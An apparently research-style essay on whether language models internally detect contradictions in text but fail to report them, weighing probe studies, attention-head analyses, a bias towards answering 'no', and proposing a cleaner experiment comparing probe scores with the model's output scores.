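In SpARE, editing features in the middle layers changes both the probe's result and the model's answer, which is evidence against the idea that the information there goes unused. But Zhao and colleagues selected those features because they predict which source the model follows. Removing the conflict probe's own direction and checking whether the answer changed would be a more direct test, which they didn't run. A model might also use the information to choose a source but be unable to use it to report the conflict.

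There is much stronger evidence that one signal outweighs another, at least when the model chooses between two answers. Small changes to a few attention heads can reverse that choice in several models. Negation is similar. The word "not" nearly always moves the scores in the right direction, but shortcut heads still favour the wrong answer.

There is less support for the idea that the middle layers have the right answer and later layers override it. If that were so, reading the answer from the middle layers should raise accuracy, but for negated prompts in Llama-3.1-8B it did so only slightly. In GPT-2 small, "Google" was ahead from the middle of the network onwards, and the last attention block shifted the prediction slightly back towards "Apple". The competing contributions seem to be mixed together over many layers, with no correct answer available early on.

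Outweighing might also explain the pattern in Gokul and colleagues' test, where models missed many contradictions but raised few false alarms. Suppose the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" is −1 for every contradictory text and −4 for every consistent one. The model then answers "no" every time, although its scores separate the two kinds of text perfectly. If the differences varied somewhat around these values, the model would answer "yes" to a few contradictory texts and to almost no consistent ones. Gokul and colleagues report only the answers, so their results can't show whether this happened.

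This example also shows why a probe's accuracy isn't directly comparable to a model's. Researchers fit the probe, including its cut-off, to labelled texts, but they don't adjust the model's cut-off between "yes" and "no". A model could therefore do worse than a probe even if all the information reached the output.

Most of the evidence that models register contradictions also comes from different tasks than the evidence that they fail to act on them. In the studies with conflict probes, the model only has to answer a factual question, not report a conflict, so an answer from the passage isn't necessarily a mistake. The detection tests do ask about contradictions, but Lin, Gokul, Islam and their colleagues recorded no hidden states. I think this mismatch is the main reason to be careful with the claim that models "know" about contradictions they fail to mention.

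Lee's study of Gemma 3 4B comes closest to a proper comparison because it tested the probes and the model's own answers on the same texts. The best probe did better than the answers, which is consistent with the model carrying a signal that its answers don't fully reflect. But the probe had the advantage of a fitted cut-off, and it may have been detecting famous puzzles.

A better experiment would ask a model whether each text in a set of matched families contradicts itself, and record three things for each text: a middle-layer probe's score, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", and its answer. If a cut-off fitted to the score difference detected contradictions as well as the probe did, the information would have reached the output, and the model's default towards "no" would explain the misses. If the probe did well but the score difference didn't, the information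 would have been lost or overridden on the way to the output. Removing the probe's direction from the hidden states and repeating the question would show whether the answer depended on that direction.
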